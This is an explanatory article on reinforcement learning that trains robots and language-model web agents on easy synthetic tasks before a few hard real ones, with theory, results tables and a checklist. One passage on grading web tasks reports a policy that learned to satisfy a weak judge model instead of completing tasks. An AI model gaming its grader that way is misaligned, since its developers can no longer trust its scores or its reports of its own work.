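# Training on many easy synthetic tasks, then on a few hard real ones, in reinforcement learning

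## The two-stage recipe and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries something, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This takes many attempts, and for much of the work people would like to automate, attempts are slow, costly or hard to score. A common approach is to train in two stages, first on plentiful, mostly easy tasks generated by a simulator or a program, and then on the few real tasks, which are mostly hard. The approach developed in robotics, and builders of language-model agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as clicking and typing, now use versions of it too.

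### Reinforcement learning in two examples

*SPARR* (Guo, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot arm that has to push plugs, averaging less than a centimetre across, into sockets. The environment is the world in which the system acts, here the arm, the parts and the physics that governs them. At each step the controller receives an observation (the joint angles and the positions of the gripper and the goal) and picks an action, here a small shift of the gripper. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. One step is a transition, and one complete attempt, from the starting position to success or time-out, is a rollout. The reward is the system's score, which on the real arm was 1 when the gripper came within 3 millimetres and 5 degrees of its goal, and 0 otherwise.

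The same terms apply to a language model that uses the web. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, with about four billion parameters, directly on live websites. The environment is a browser with a site loaded, and one site can hold many tasks, such as finding a price or comparing two flights. The observation is a screenshot with the page address and a short text on what the last action did. There are 13 possible actions, including clicking, typing and scrolling. A rollout ends when the model signals that it is finished or runs out of steps. The reward comes only after that, when a second model, GPT-4.1, reads the record and judges whether the task is done.

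In both cases the aim is the policy with the highest expected total reward, $J$. Policy-gradient methods pursue it by adjusting the network's parameters, $\theta$, in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\, A_t\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is a rollout, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$, and $A_t$, the advantage, measures how much better things went than expected. The formula amounts to a simple instruction: make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely.

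Judging whether an attempt did better than expected requires a baseline. Many methods learn one with a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from a state or action. Yang and colleagues instead run several attempts at the same task, subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and two attempts out of five succeed. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.22 and each failure about −0.82, and every word the model produced in an attempt is assigned that attempt's advantage. If all five fail, the differences are all zero and there is nothing to learn from, so Yang and colleagues discard such groups.

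The basic argument for starting with easy tasks is that a policy that never succeeds gets no information about how to improve. When Guo and colleagues gave an existing real-robot method 20 successful demonstrations and half an hour on the arm, it had so few successes that it performed poorly. Yang and colleagues saw something similar on web tasks. Reinforcement learning from the original model raised success on hard tasks by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 22.3 points when the model had first imitated 412 successful rollouts by a larger one. The preparation there was imitation rather than easy synthetic tasks, but the same argument applies.

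### The steps

The recipe has four.

1. Build synthetic tasks, in an environment that resets itself and scores each rollout automatically.
2. Train the policy on them until its success rate stops rising. This is the synthetic stage. It may follow a curriculum, a rule that decides which tasks the policy trains on at each point, usually easier ones first.
3. Continue training on the few real tasks. This is the real stage, or fine-tuning.
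4. Test on held-out real tasks, which have played no part in training or in generating the synthetic tasks.

Guo and colleagues ran 128 simulated arms in parallel, collected 25 million steps within a day, and chose ten tasks on which the simulated policies succeeded more than 99% of the time. With no further training, which robotics researchers call zero-shot transfer, policies of this kind succeed up to about 80% of the time on the real arm. The drop comes from the reality gap, the difference between simulated and real observations, dynamics and rewards. For example, the simulated friction is slightly wrong, and the estimated position of the socket is off by up to a millimetre. Guo and colleagues then used the simulated policy to collect 20 successful real rollouts and spent half an hour training a second, corrective policy on top of it. Success rose to between 95% and 100%. At 15 actions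 a second, half an hour allows at most 27,000 actions, about a thousandth of the number of simulated steps.

Their test was less strict than step 4 requires. Each figure comes from 20 attempts on the parts the policy had trained on, with fresh noise in the goal position, so it shows that the arm mastered those parts but not how it would do on others. Such a result could hide overfitting to the hard set, meaning improvement on the real tasks in training without improvement on held-out ones. The real stage also risks forgetting, in which the policy loses skills it had after the synthetic stage.

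In the web example, Yang and colleagues carried out only the real-task stage of the recipe. *WebHarbor* (2026) covers the synthetic stage. Its 57 contributors, working with coding agents, rebuilt 153 real websites as offline copies with 3,518 tasks. They started from the same imitation-trained model as Yang and colleagues, trained it with reinforcement learning only on the copies, and then tested it on live sites.

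### Two changes at once

Tasks change from easy to hard and from synthetic to real between the two stages. People tend to treat these as one change because simulators usually simplify, but easy real tasks and hard synthetic tasks also exist.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | A simulated peg with 2 mm of clearance; looking up a fact on a rebuilt website | A simulated peg with 0.02 mm of clearance; logging in and changing a booking on a rebuilt website |
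| Real | A loose peg on a physical arm; looking up a fact on a live website | A tight peg on a physical arm; a long purchase with many conditions on a live website |

Synthetic web tasks can be easier or harder than real ones. On rebuilt copies of the 15 sites in WebVoyager, a benchmark of live-web tasks, four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 points higher than on the live sites, because the copies never block a visitor or go out of date. But *WebHarbor* also includes tasks that require logging in, booking and buying, which live benchmarks mostly lack. On the suite's own 306-task test, its trained agent passed 30.0% of tasks when graded by scripts and 41.5% when graded by a model. The same agent completed 81.2% of the live WebVoyager tasks. The benchmarks use different graders, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points or more, so the synthetic test appears to have been much harder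 for this agent.

The distinction matters most when a policy does well in simulation and badly on the real job. The cause could be the move from synthetic to real tasks, which calls for a more faithful simulator, or the move from easy to hard ones, which calls for harder synthetic tasks. A developer can find out which with a quick test of the policy, either on hard tasks in the simulator or on easy tasks in reality.

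### Why real tasks are scarce

Physical robots run in real time and need someone to look after them. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, Yarden As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 100 training runs on an arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car, and a person returned the machine to its starting state after each rollout. A physical robot also cannot safely begin with random actions, as a simulated one can, so learning from scratch on hardware is dangerous as well as slow.

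Grading also takes people. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a chess-playing arm, a person resets the king after every trial and records the furthest milestone the arm reached, so each policy gets a few dozen trials. The study concerns imitation of demonstrations, not reinforcement learning, but it gives an idea of how much human work simulation can save. With 128 real demonstrations, a policy succeeded in 18 of 25 trials if it had first trained in simulation, and in 2 of 25 if it had not.

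A browser takes almost no resources to open, but training on live websites has other problems. *SynthAgent* (2025) notes that live sites keep changing, ask visitors to solve CAPTCHAs, and may treat heavy automated traffic as an attack. In WebHarbor's tests of two live benchmarks, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one, and site changes had made 22% of the other obsolete. Some actions are also irreversible, so an untrained agent can't practise buying plane tickets ten thousand times on a real airline's site.

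Success is also harder to check on real websites. If the developer owns the database, a program can confirm that it contains the right booking. On someone else's website, there is usually only a screenshot and a final answer to judge from. Yang and colleagues began with 292,000 candidate web tasks and kept about 2,200 after removing near-duplicates, unstable sites and overlaps with their tests. For the reward, they paid for about 43,200 judgements by GPT-4.1, at about $545 per training run. With a weaker judge, the training reward rose while actual success fell, because the policy had learned to satisfy the judge instead of doing the task.

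Their project also shows that the scarcity should not be overstated. They collected about 54,000 rollouts on live sites and raised success on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 live-web tasks, from 47% to 67%. Web agents can practice on real sites, but practice that is stable, harmless and checkable is scarce. Several groups have therefore built substitutes. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a coding agent rebuilds a site from screenshots, together with a database that a checking program can query. *MintAct* (2026) trains an agent for websites and other software using thousands of artificial sites and 10,000 generated tasks, all served from local machines.

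### Where the two ideas came from

The two changes in the recipe have separate histories. Training from easy to hard goes back at least to Elman's *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in an artificial language with nested relative clauses. The network failed when trained on the whole language at once, but succeeded when Elman began with 10,000 simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones by 25 percentage points in each of four further phases, until no simple ones were left. Elman also noted that some problems need all the data from the start. *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997), by Douglas Rohde and David Plaut, disputed the main result, reporting that these networks can learn such languages without starting simple and that holding back the complex examples often did harm.

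The name "curriculum learning" comes from *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009), which tested a two-step schedule much like the recipe's. A network first learned to tell apart squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then moved on to rectangles, ellipses and triangles of every shape. It did best when it spent half of the permitted training time on the easy set. The easy images were extra data, which might have explained the gain, so the researchers also trained a network on both sets mixed together, and it did significantly worse. The task was image classification, with no actions or rewards, and both sets were computer-generated, so the experiment tests only the change in difficulty.

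Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020) survey work of this kind in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*. They define a curriculum over tasks as a graph in which an arrow from one task to another means training on the first before the second, and every path ends at the target task. They found that people had designed most curricula by hand. They also ask whether training on the preparatory tasks should count toward the total. If it does, Guo and colleagues' half hour on the arm is somewhat less impressive, because it came after a day of simulation. The two-stage recipe makes sense when synthetic practice takes so few resources compared with real practice that one can nearly ignore them.

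Domain randomisation is the best-known tool for moving from synthetic to real. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector only on simulated images, giving the objects random, deliberately unrealistic textures. On real camera images, it located objects to within 1.5 centimetres. Their idea was that if the simulated worlds vary enough, the real one will look like just another variation. Engineers now also randomise friction, mass and other physical settings. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), they first calibrate the simulator against the physical system and then randomise, so that the range of simulated worlds covers the real one.

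### Three meanings of generalisation

People often justify the recipe by saying that the policy "generalises". In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that the word is underspecified unless one states how training and testing differ, and that a method that helps with one kind of difference may hurt with another. Three kinds of difference matter for the two-stage recipe.

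The mildest kind of generalisation is to new instances of the same task. Procgen, a set of video games that generate their own levels, tests this by training a policy on 200 levels and then having it play others from the same generator. For the robot arm, a new instance is a socket in a different position. When Guo and colleagues moved the socket by 2 centimetres, their fine-tuned policy still did 38.6% better than the one trained only in simulation, averaged over the positions they tried.

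Generalisation to harder tasks is more demanding because the test tasks lie outside the training range. For example, a policy that has learned to stack three blocks has to stack six. Guo and colleagues took a policy trained in simulation to place a cap on a cylinder with 0.5 to 1 millimetre of clearance, and tested it on inserting a gear with 0.005 to 0.014 millimetres. On this and two other unfamiliar insertions, the transferred policies succeeded 40% to 70% of the time before any real-world training. That is a useful start, but the parts and physics changed along with the difficulty, so these success rates don't isolate the effect of difficulty.

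Moving from synthetic to real tasks requires a policy to generalise to new environments. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on a simulated hexagonal peg, without a training stage on real tasks. It succeeded in 95% of attempts across eight real insertion tasks that were not in its training. The web results are more mixed. The WebHarbor contributors kept all 15 WebVoyager sites out of training, and success on the live versions rose from 60.2% to 81.2%, though only the earlier figure counts blocked attempts. On WebArena, a separately built family of self-hosted sites, the same training raised success from 26.1% to 28.8%, or about six more of the 226 tasks.

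## Deciding whether easy synthetic tasks can prepare a policy for hard real ones

Practice on copied websites helped the WebHarbor agent on live sites but hardly at all on WebArena. Four conditions matter when a developer is judging, before building anything, which result to expect. The starting policy must fail at the real tasks nearly always, but become capable of solving some of them after practice. The simulator must behave enough like the real environment for the practice to carry over. The synthetic tasks must exercise the skills that the real ones need. And the policy must see the same kinds of observations and use the same actions in both places.

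### Exploration

Suppose a task has ten steps and gives a reward only at the end, and only if every step went right. A policy that gets each step right half the time, independently, completes the task with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about one attempt in 1,000. At 90% per step, the probability is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so less than doubling the reliability per step makes success more than 350 times as frequent.

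Reinforcement learning needs those successes. For example, Yang and colleagues' method learns only from groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures. With groups of five, the policy that is 50% reliable per step produces a useful group on about one task in 205, and the 90% policy does so on about seven in eight. Training first on easy synthetic tasks, where attempts require very few resources, can raise reliability per step so that the policy succeeds often enough to learn from the real tasks.

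Real tasks can be easier or harder than this arithmetic implies. An agent can often undo a wrong click, which makes success more likely than the product of the per-step success rates. But some steps are usually much harder than others. If nine steps are trivial and the policy gets the tenth right once in 1,000 tries, it completes the task once in 1,000 attempts, and more practice on the other nine won't help. The synthetic tasks therefore have to include the step that fails. Longer tasks also require higher reliability per step. Over 100 steps, 90% reliability per step yields one success in about 38,000 attempts, and succeeding one time in three takes about 98.9%.

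Li, Zhai and colleagues (2022) turn the argument into a theorem in *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum*. They consider an environment with $S$ states and a family of tasks that share the same dynamics and differ only in what earns a reward, such as which square of a grid is the goal. The policy learns by policy gradient. An earlier analysis had shown that this method needs a number of updates polynomial in $S$ once the policy is nearly optimal. From an arbitrary start, the same analysis guaranteed convergence only after roughly $S^{2S^3}$ updates. This bound is already about $10^{26}$ for three states, so it is too weak to be useful and shouldn't be read as a forecast of training time.

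Li and colleagues get around the slow phase by keeping the learner close to an optimum throughout. The learner solves a sequence of $K$ tasks that ends with the hard one, and begins each task with the solution to the one before. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between neighbouring tasks, and suppose their rewards differ by at most $L\Delta$ in any state. The old solution then falls short of the best policy for the new task by at most

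$$\frac{2L\Delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. If $\Delta$ is small enough, on the order of $1/S^2$, every task starts in the fast phase. The whole sequence then takes on the order of $KS$ updates with $S^3$ samples each. The method also begins some rollouts in states that the previous solution tends to visit, which puts the learner near the edge of what it can already do.

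The theorem makes three demanding assumptions, and the last two are harder to meet. First, the initial task must be easy enough that the policy starts close to its optimum, which can be arranged by placing the goal next to the starting position. Second, neighbouring tasks must be very close together, but a recipe with a single jump from synthetic to real tasks has one large gap. Third, the dynamics must stay the same, so the theorem covers the change from easy to hard tasks but not the change from simulation to reality.

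Li and colleagues' experiments, all in simulation, suggest that easy tasks help most when the hard task gives an unprepared policy no reward. A four-legged robot in a maze could not reach the far goal when it trained on that goal alone. With a path of intermediate goals, different versions of the method got between 36% and 95% of the way along the path in 3 million steps. The curriculum mattered much less on four running tasks, where the robot earns some reward at every step for its speed. After a million steps on those tasks, their method scored between 2% below and 15% above direct training.

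### Closeness of the simulator to reality

The simulation lemma, a standard result, bounds how much return a policy can lose when it moves from simulation to the real system. The proof is short enough to give in full.

Let the real environment and the simulator share the same states, actions and rewards, with each reward between 0 and $r_{\max}$. They differ in what happens next: after a given state and action, the next state follows the distribution $P$ in reality and $\hat P$ in simulation. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest such distance over all states and actions. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the total discounted reward that the policy can expect from there, and it lies between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. For a fixed policy, value satisfies

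$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')], \qquad \hat V(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\hat V(s')].$$

Subtracting one equation from the other, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(s')]$, gives

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(s')]\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(s') - \hat V(s')].$$

The first bracket averages one function over two distributions that disagree about at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability. Since the function varies by at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the bracket is at most $\varepsilon r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The second term is at most $\gamma D$, where $D$ is the largest gap between $V$ and $\hat V$ in any state. So $D \le \gamma\varepsilon r_{\max}/(1-\gamma) + \gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives

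$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A fairly long task with a good simulator might have $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $r_{\max} = 1$. The bound is then $0.99 \times 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99$, and the largest possible value is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. For a policy with a perfect score of 100 in simulation, the lemma guarantees a real value of at least 1.

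Part of this is slack in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion lets a fresh 1% of the probability go wrong at every step without end, until more than all of it has gone wrong. They track instead how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. That yields a bound of

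$$r_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}\right),$$

which is about 50 for the same numbers. No better bound is possible, because a simple case reaches it. Imagine an arm that earns 1 for every step it holds a part. In simulation it never lets go, while in reality it drops the part with probability 1% per step and cannot pick it up again.

With $\varepsilon$ fixed at 0.01, the possible loss as a share of the maximum value depends strongly on how far ahead the task reaches:

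| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Steps that count, about $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Classic bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999% | 91% |

These figures compare one policy in two environments. A developer who picks the policy that does best in the simulator can lose twice as much relative to the policy that is best in the real environment, because the simulator may overestimate the chosen policy's value and underestimate the better one's. At $\gamma = 0.99$, twice the tight bound is 99.5 out of 100, so even the improved proof guarantees almost nothing.

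The overlap argument also applies to the ten-step task with a single reward at the end. With a simulator error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ per step, a policy's real success rate can differ from its simulated one by at most $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10 percentage points. Over 100 steps the limit is 63 points. A rule of thumb is to multiply the error per step by the number of steps, and to distrust simulated success once the product is close to 1.

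Policies often do better in practice than the worst-case bound, for two reasons. First, only errors along the policy's own path count. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the gap as a discounted sum of the one-step errors that the policy meets in its real rollouts, so a simulator can be badly wrong about situations the policy never enters without widening the gap. Second, total variation can be large even when the physical difference is tiny. If two noiseless simulators place a peg a tenth of a millimetre apart, their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, although the policy may cope equally well with either. This is one way a policy like Guo and colleagues' could do well on real insertions with no real training, even though the lemma gives no guarantee in that case.

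The lemma also concerns a policy that stops learning when it leaves the simulator, whereas the recipe continues training on real tasks. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this fine-tuning can fail to correct the simulator's errors. It constructs environments where a learner that starts from the simulator's best policy and mixes in random actions needs on the order of $2^H$ real rollouts to do appreciably better than the simulator's error allows, where $H$ is the number of steps. For ten steps that is 1,024 rollouts, and for 50 steps about $10^{15}$. The learner needs so many because the policy keeps to a route that works in simulation, which yields too little information about what works in reality.

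Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train a set of varied policies in simulation, run them on the real system with some random actions added, and learn the real policy from the resulting data. A flawed simulator can teach an arm to touch a puck in many ways even when it can't teach the arm to push the puck to a target, because touching takes less precision. On a physical arm pushing a puck, this method solved the task in six out of six trials, while the usual transfer solved it in none out of six. They also prove that the number of real rollouts needed with this method grows only polynomially with $H$. The theorem still requires an accurate simulator. In their worked case, the error per step must be below $1/(8192H)$, or about 0.00001 for ten steps.

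Domain randomisation, which trains a policy across many simulated worlds, is another way to handle an inexact simulator. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* proves that, under mild conditions, such a policy can do well in reality without any real samples, and stresses that the policy needs memory. A policy that sees only the current state cannot tell a slippery floor from a rough one, but one that remembers its last few steps can work it out and adjust. The range of simulated worlds should stay modest, because the known bound on the loss from uniform randomisation grows with $N^3 \log N$, where $N$ is the number of candidate simulators (*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, 2025). Going from 10 candidates to 20 makes that expression about ten times larger. The paper instead studies using recorded real data to concentrate the randomisation on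 plausible settings.

### What many source tasks buy

Exploration and simulator accuracy concern one task at a time. Training on easy tasks first also relies on the hope that practice on many small tasks teaches reusable skills, such as a way of reading web pages that works on every later site.

The clearest result comes from ordinary prediction, where there are no actions. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, suppose that inputs have $d$ dimensions, but that every task depends on the same $k$ features of the input, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. Each task combines the features with its own weights. The learner sees $T$ source tasks with $n_1$ examples each, works out the features from all of them together, and then meets a new task with only $n_2$ examples. Up to constants and logarithms, its error on the new task is at most

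$$\frac{dk}{n_1 T} + \frac{k}{n_2},$$

compared with $d/n_2$ for a learner that has only the new task.

With 1,000 input dimensions, 10 shared features, 100 source tasks of 1,000 examples each, and 100 examples of the new task, the first term is $10{,}000/100{,}000 = 0.1$ and the second is $10/100 = 0.1$, for a total of 0.2. Learning the new task alone to the same accuracy would take about 5,000 examples instead of 100. The source tasks provide the data for finding the features, so the new task's examples are needed only for learning how to combine them. Ten times as much source data would lower the total to 0.11, and no amount would bring it below 0.1, because the remaining error depends only on examples of the new task.

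Two of the assumptions apply directly to building tasks. The source inputs must cover the kinds of input in the new task, and the error grows as that coverage gets thinner. The source tasks must also be diverse enough to use all $k$ features in different combinations. Ten thousand versions of "find the price of this item" use the same few features, so in this analysis they count for little more than one task.

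*Provable Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) studies source tasks that share a feature function but differ in dynamics and rewards. Above a threshold number of tasks, learning them together takes fewer samples than learning them one by one, even though the learner's own behaviour determines what data it gets. On a new task, the policy's shortfall from the best policy has two parts. One comes from errors in the learned features, and the other shrinks with the square root of the amount of practice on the new task, so halving it takes four times as much real practice.

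Both results rely on features with a simple mathematical form. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to unknown non-linear features, the kind that a neural network learns. In its bound, the term for learning the features is divided among all the tasks, so each task's share shrinks as tasks are added, leaving only the term for learning the task's own weights. Lu, Yue and colleagues attribute this reduction to the shared feature extractor, which receives samples from every task at once. None of the three results provides a way to tell in advance whether a synthetic task and a real one share their features, so deciding that still takes judgement and experiment.

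### The same observations and actions

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) systematically tested how well training in one environment transfers to others. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using five text environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA has the agent answer questions with a search engine, TextCraft has it craft items from Minecraft, ALFWorld involves household chores, and BabyAI is a grid world with objects to find and move. They trained each model with reinforcement learning in one environment and then tested it in all five, with eight attempts at every test task.

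A model gained an average of 51 points at the smaller size and 41 at the larger in the environment where it trained, but only 3.32 and 3.44 points in the four environments it had not seen. Of the 40 transfers, 28 were positive, but few were large. Training on easy tasks carried over well to hard tasks in the same environment, so for these agents a change of environment was a far bigger obstacle than a change of difficulty.

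The average hides a wide spread. The table gives the change in the 7B model's score, in points, after training in one environment (rows) and testing in each of the five (columns):

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
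| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The largest gain on an unseen environment was 18.48 points, when a policy trained on SearchQA was tested on WebShop. Training transferred because both environments require the agent to search and then pick the relevant part out of a long result, using nearly the same action. In the example that Xi and colleagues examined, the model pasted the whole instruction into WebShop's search bar before training, but searched for the key details afterward.

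Transfer was worst from BabyAI to WebShop, where the score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute this to BabyAI listing the available actions at every step. They say the model came to depend on the list, its longer-range reasoning declined, and it could no longer produce valid actions in an environment without one.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The 3B model trained on the same lists, and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. The 7B model that did so badly in the shop also improved slightly on TextCraft and ALFWorld, which offer no such list either. Training on BabyAI with the list removed would test the idea directly. Whatever the cause, a synthetic stage can leave a policy worse at the real task than it was before, and the averages would not have revealed it. (Further training on WebShop itself later more than made up the loss, taking the score to 83.60.)

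Transfer also depends on the target environment. Nearly every source helped on TextCraft and BabyAI, which need little background knowledge. ALFWorld was hard to transfer to, which Xi and colleagues attribute to its strict checking of actions and its sparse feedback. It answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens," so an agent with slightly wrong habits can't learn from the response how to correct them. Many real systems give similarly unhelpful error messages.

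Generating practice tasks inside the target environment can keep the interface identical. In *State2State* (2026), an agent explores an environment and the states it finds become goals, so a program can check success and nobody has to write tasks. Practicing on these goals improved later reinforcement learning on human-written tasks. The experiments used small models and text environments whose states a program can reproduce, unlike those of live websites. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a few small environments and also found improvement on larger maps and longer task sequences, with some improvement in environments the model had not met. Like Xi and colleagues' result, this suggests that training transfers more reliably to harder versions of a familiar environment than to new environments.

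### A checklist

A developer can answer most of these questions with a few days of measurement, before paying for a full synthetic stage.

1. **Does the starting policy ever succeed on the real tasks?** Run it eight times on each of a few dozen. At a 10% success rate, 57% of such groups contain at least one success. At 1% the figure is 8%, and at 0.1% it is under 1%, which is where easy practice has the most to offer.
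2. **Where do the failures happen?** Find the step at which most rollouts go wrong and confirm that the synthetic tasks contain it. If they don't, high scores in simulation will mean little.
3. **How quickly does the simulator drift?** Replay recorded real actions in it and count how often the outcome differs enough to call for a different next action. Multiply that rate by the number of steps in the task. If the product is close to 1 or above, don't count on zero-shot transfer, and consider using the simulator to learn varied exploratory behaviour.
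4. **Do the synthetic tasks cover the skills?** List what the real tasks demand and check that each demand appears in several different combinations. Another thousand copies of a covered task add little.
5. **Is the interface the same?** Compare the observations and actions one by one, and remove any help that the real environment will not give, such as lists of valid actions, hints or unusually clear error messages.
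6. **Does a small pilot help?** Fine-tune two policies with the same small budget of real rollouts, one with a short synthetic stage behind it and one without, and compare them on held-out real tasks. Include the score before fine-tuning, since that is where damage like BabyAI's shows up.

### When to train on real tasks alone

The synthetic stage is unnecessary when the starting policy already succeeds fairly often and real attempts are practical. The clearest example is Yang and colleagues' web agent, which improved by practising on live sites with no synthetic tasks. It had first imitated successful rollouts, so a few hundred good demonstrations can sometimes replace the easy tasks.

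Training on easy synthetic tasks first is also hard to justify for short tasks that give some reward at every step. The policy gets a signal from its first attempts, so a curriculum adds only modest gains, like those Li and colleagues saw with their running robots.

Some real tasks can't be simulated well enough for the simulator to be useful. If success depends on how a particular customer reacts to an email, a program that generates the reactions relies on someone's guess about that customer, and the policy will learn whatever succeeds under that guess. Long tasks make this worse because the error accumulates with every exchange. In such cases, a small number of accurately scored real attempts is better training data than any number of simulated ones.

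A developer whose only synthetic tasks have a different interface from the real ones, and who cannot change it, should run the pilot first and be ready to drop the synthetic tasks. The 7B model would have scored nearly three times as high in the shop without the grid-world training.

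## Building the synthetic tasks

A synthetic task needs a starting state, rules for what happens after each action, an instruction, and a check that turns the outcome into a reward. Engineers used to write all of these by hand. Programs and language models can now write most of them for a few cents to a dollar, so the developer's work shifts to finding broken tasks.

### Randomised physics

For robots, a physics engine supplies the rules. The developer loads models of the robot and the objects, writes a reward function, and picks the ranges for domain randomisation. Thousands of simulated copies then run in parallel, each with its own settings. Scoring is easy because the simulator stores the position of every object.

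Running many simulators at once can hurt learning if the algorithm stays the same. As and colleagues use Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that stores old transitions and learns from them repeatedly. Popular versions update the networks once each time all the simulators advance by one step. With ten simulators that is one update per ten transitions, but with 8,192 it is one per 8,192, and the policy learns too little from its data. As and colleagues tried between 4 and 128 updates per step. More updates improved results up to a point that depended on the task, and beyond it they mostly made training take longer.

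Simulated tasks are typically flawed because the engine leaves out some of the physics. In simulation, their arm learned to find, grasp and lift a cube. The real arm found the cube but often failed to pick it up, mainly because the simulator modelled the contact between gripper and cube inaccurately and the camera images looked different. Their race car parked correctly in simulation but often overshot on the real track. Randomising the engine's settings over a wider range helps when one of them has the wrong value, but not with physics the engine has no setting for.

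### Generated levels and puzzles

Programs can generate written problems much as Procgen generates game levels. In *SCALER*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) turned programming-contest problems into puzzle generators. A language model read each problem and extracted the quantities that set its size, such as the length of a list. The researchers kept 4,973 problems that had a single correct answer that was a number, a list or a string. The model then wrote a program to produce random inputs of any requested size, and known solutions to the contest problem supplied the answers.

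Two tests filter out bad generators. The breadth test runs several independent solutions on inputs of many sizes and rejects the generator if they disagree, which catches malformed inputs and problems with more than one valid answer. The depth test calls the generator repeatedly at one size and rejects it if the answers are too similar, because a policy could then guess the answer. This left 2,739 usable generators, covering about 55% of the problems.

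A generator can pass both tests and still produce random inputs that leave out the hard part of its problem. One problem in the paper's appendix gives a list of numbers and lets the solver flip the signs of a stretch at the start and a stretch at the end to make the total as large as possible. The printed generator draws only positive numbers, so flipping never helps and the answer is always the plain sum. In another problem, the solver may move only between items with different tags, but the generator gives every item its own tag, so the rule never rules out a move. The printed code may be a shortened version, since the first generator would crash at the higher difficulty levels, which require more distinct numbers than it has to draw from. Still, generated puzzles are worth checking for inputs that leave out the hard part. One way is to run a deliberately naive solution, such as plain addition,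 and discard any generator on which it scores well.

### Programs with a database behind them

The rules of shopping, booking and office software are mostly bookkeeping, and a language model can write them as code. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pipeline called Agent World Model, in which GPT-5 writes each part in the order a software team might.

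1. Starting from 100 names of popular websites, the model invents 1,000 services that store and change records, from pet-sitting to warehouse inventory. Filters remove near-duplicates and limit the number of services in any one category.
2. It writes ten user tasks for each service.
3. It designs the database that those tasks need and fills it with sample records.
4. It specifies the tools that an agent may call, about 35 per service, and writes the code behind them, about 2,000 lines.
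5. For each task, it writes a program that compares the database before and after an attempt.

The pipeline runs each piece of code and, if it crashes, returns the error to the model for another try, up to five times. Generation cost about $57 per 100 samples, of which $24 went to specifying the tools.

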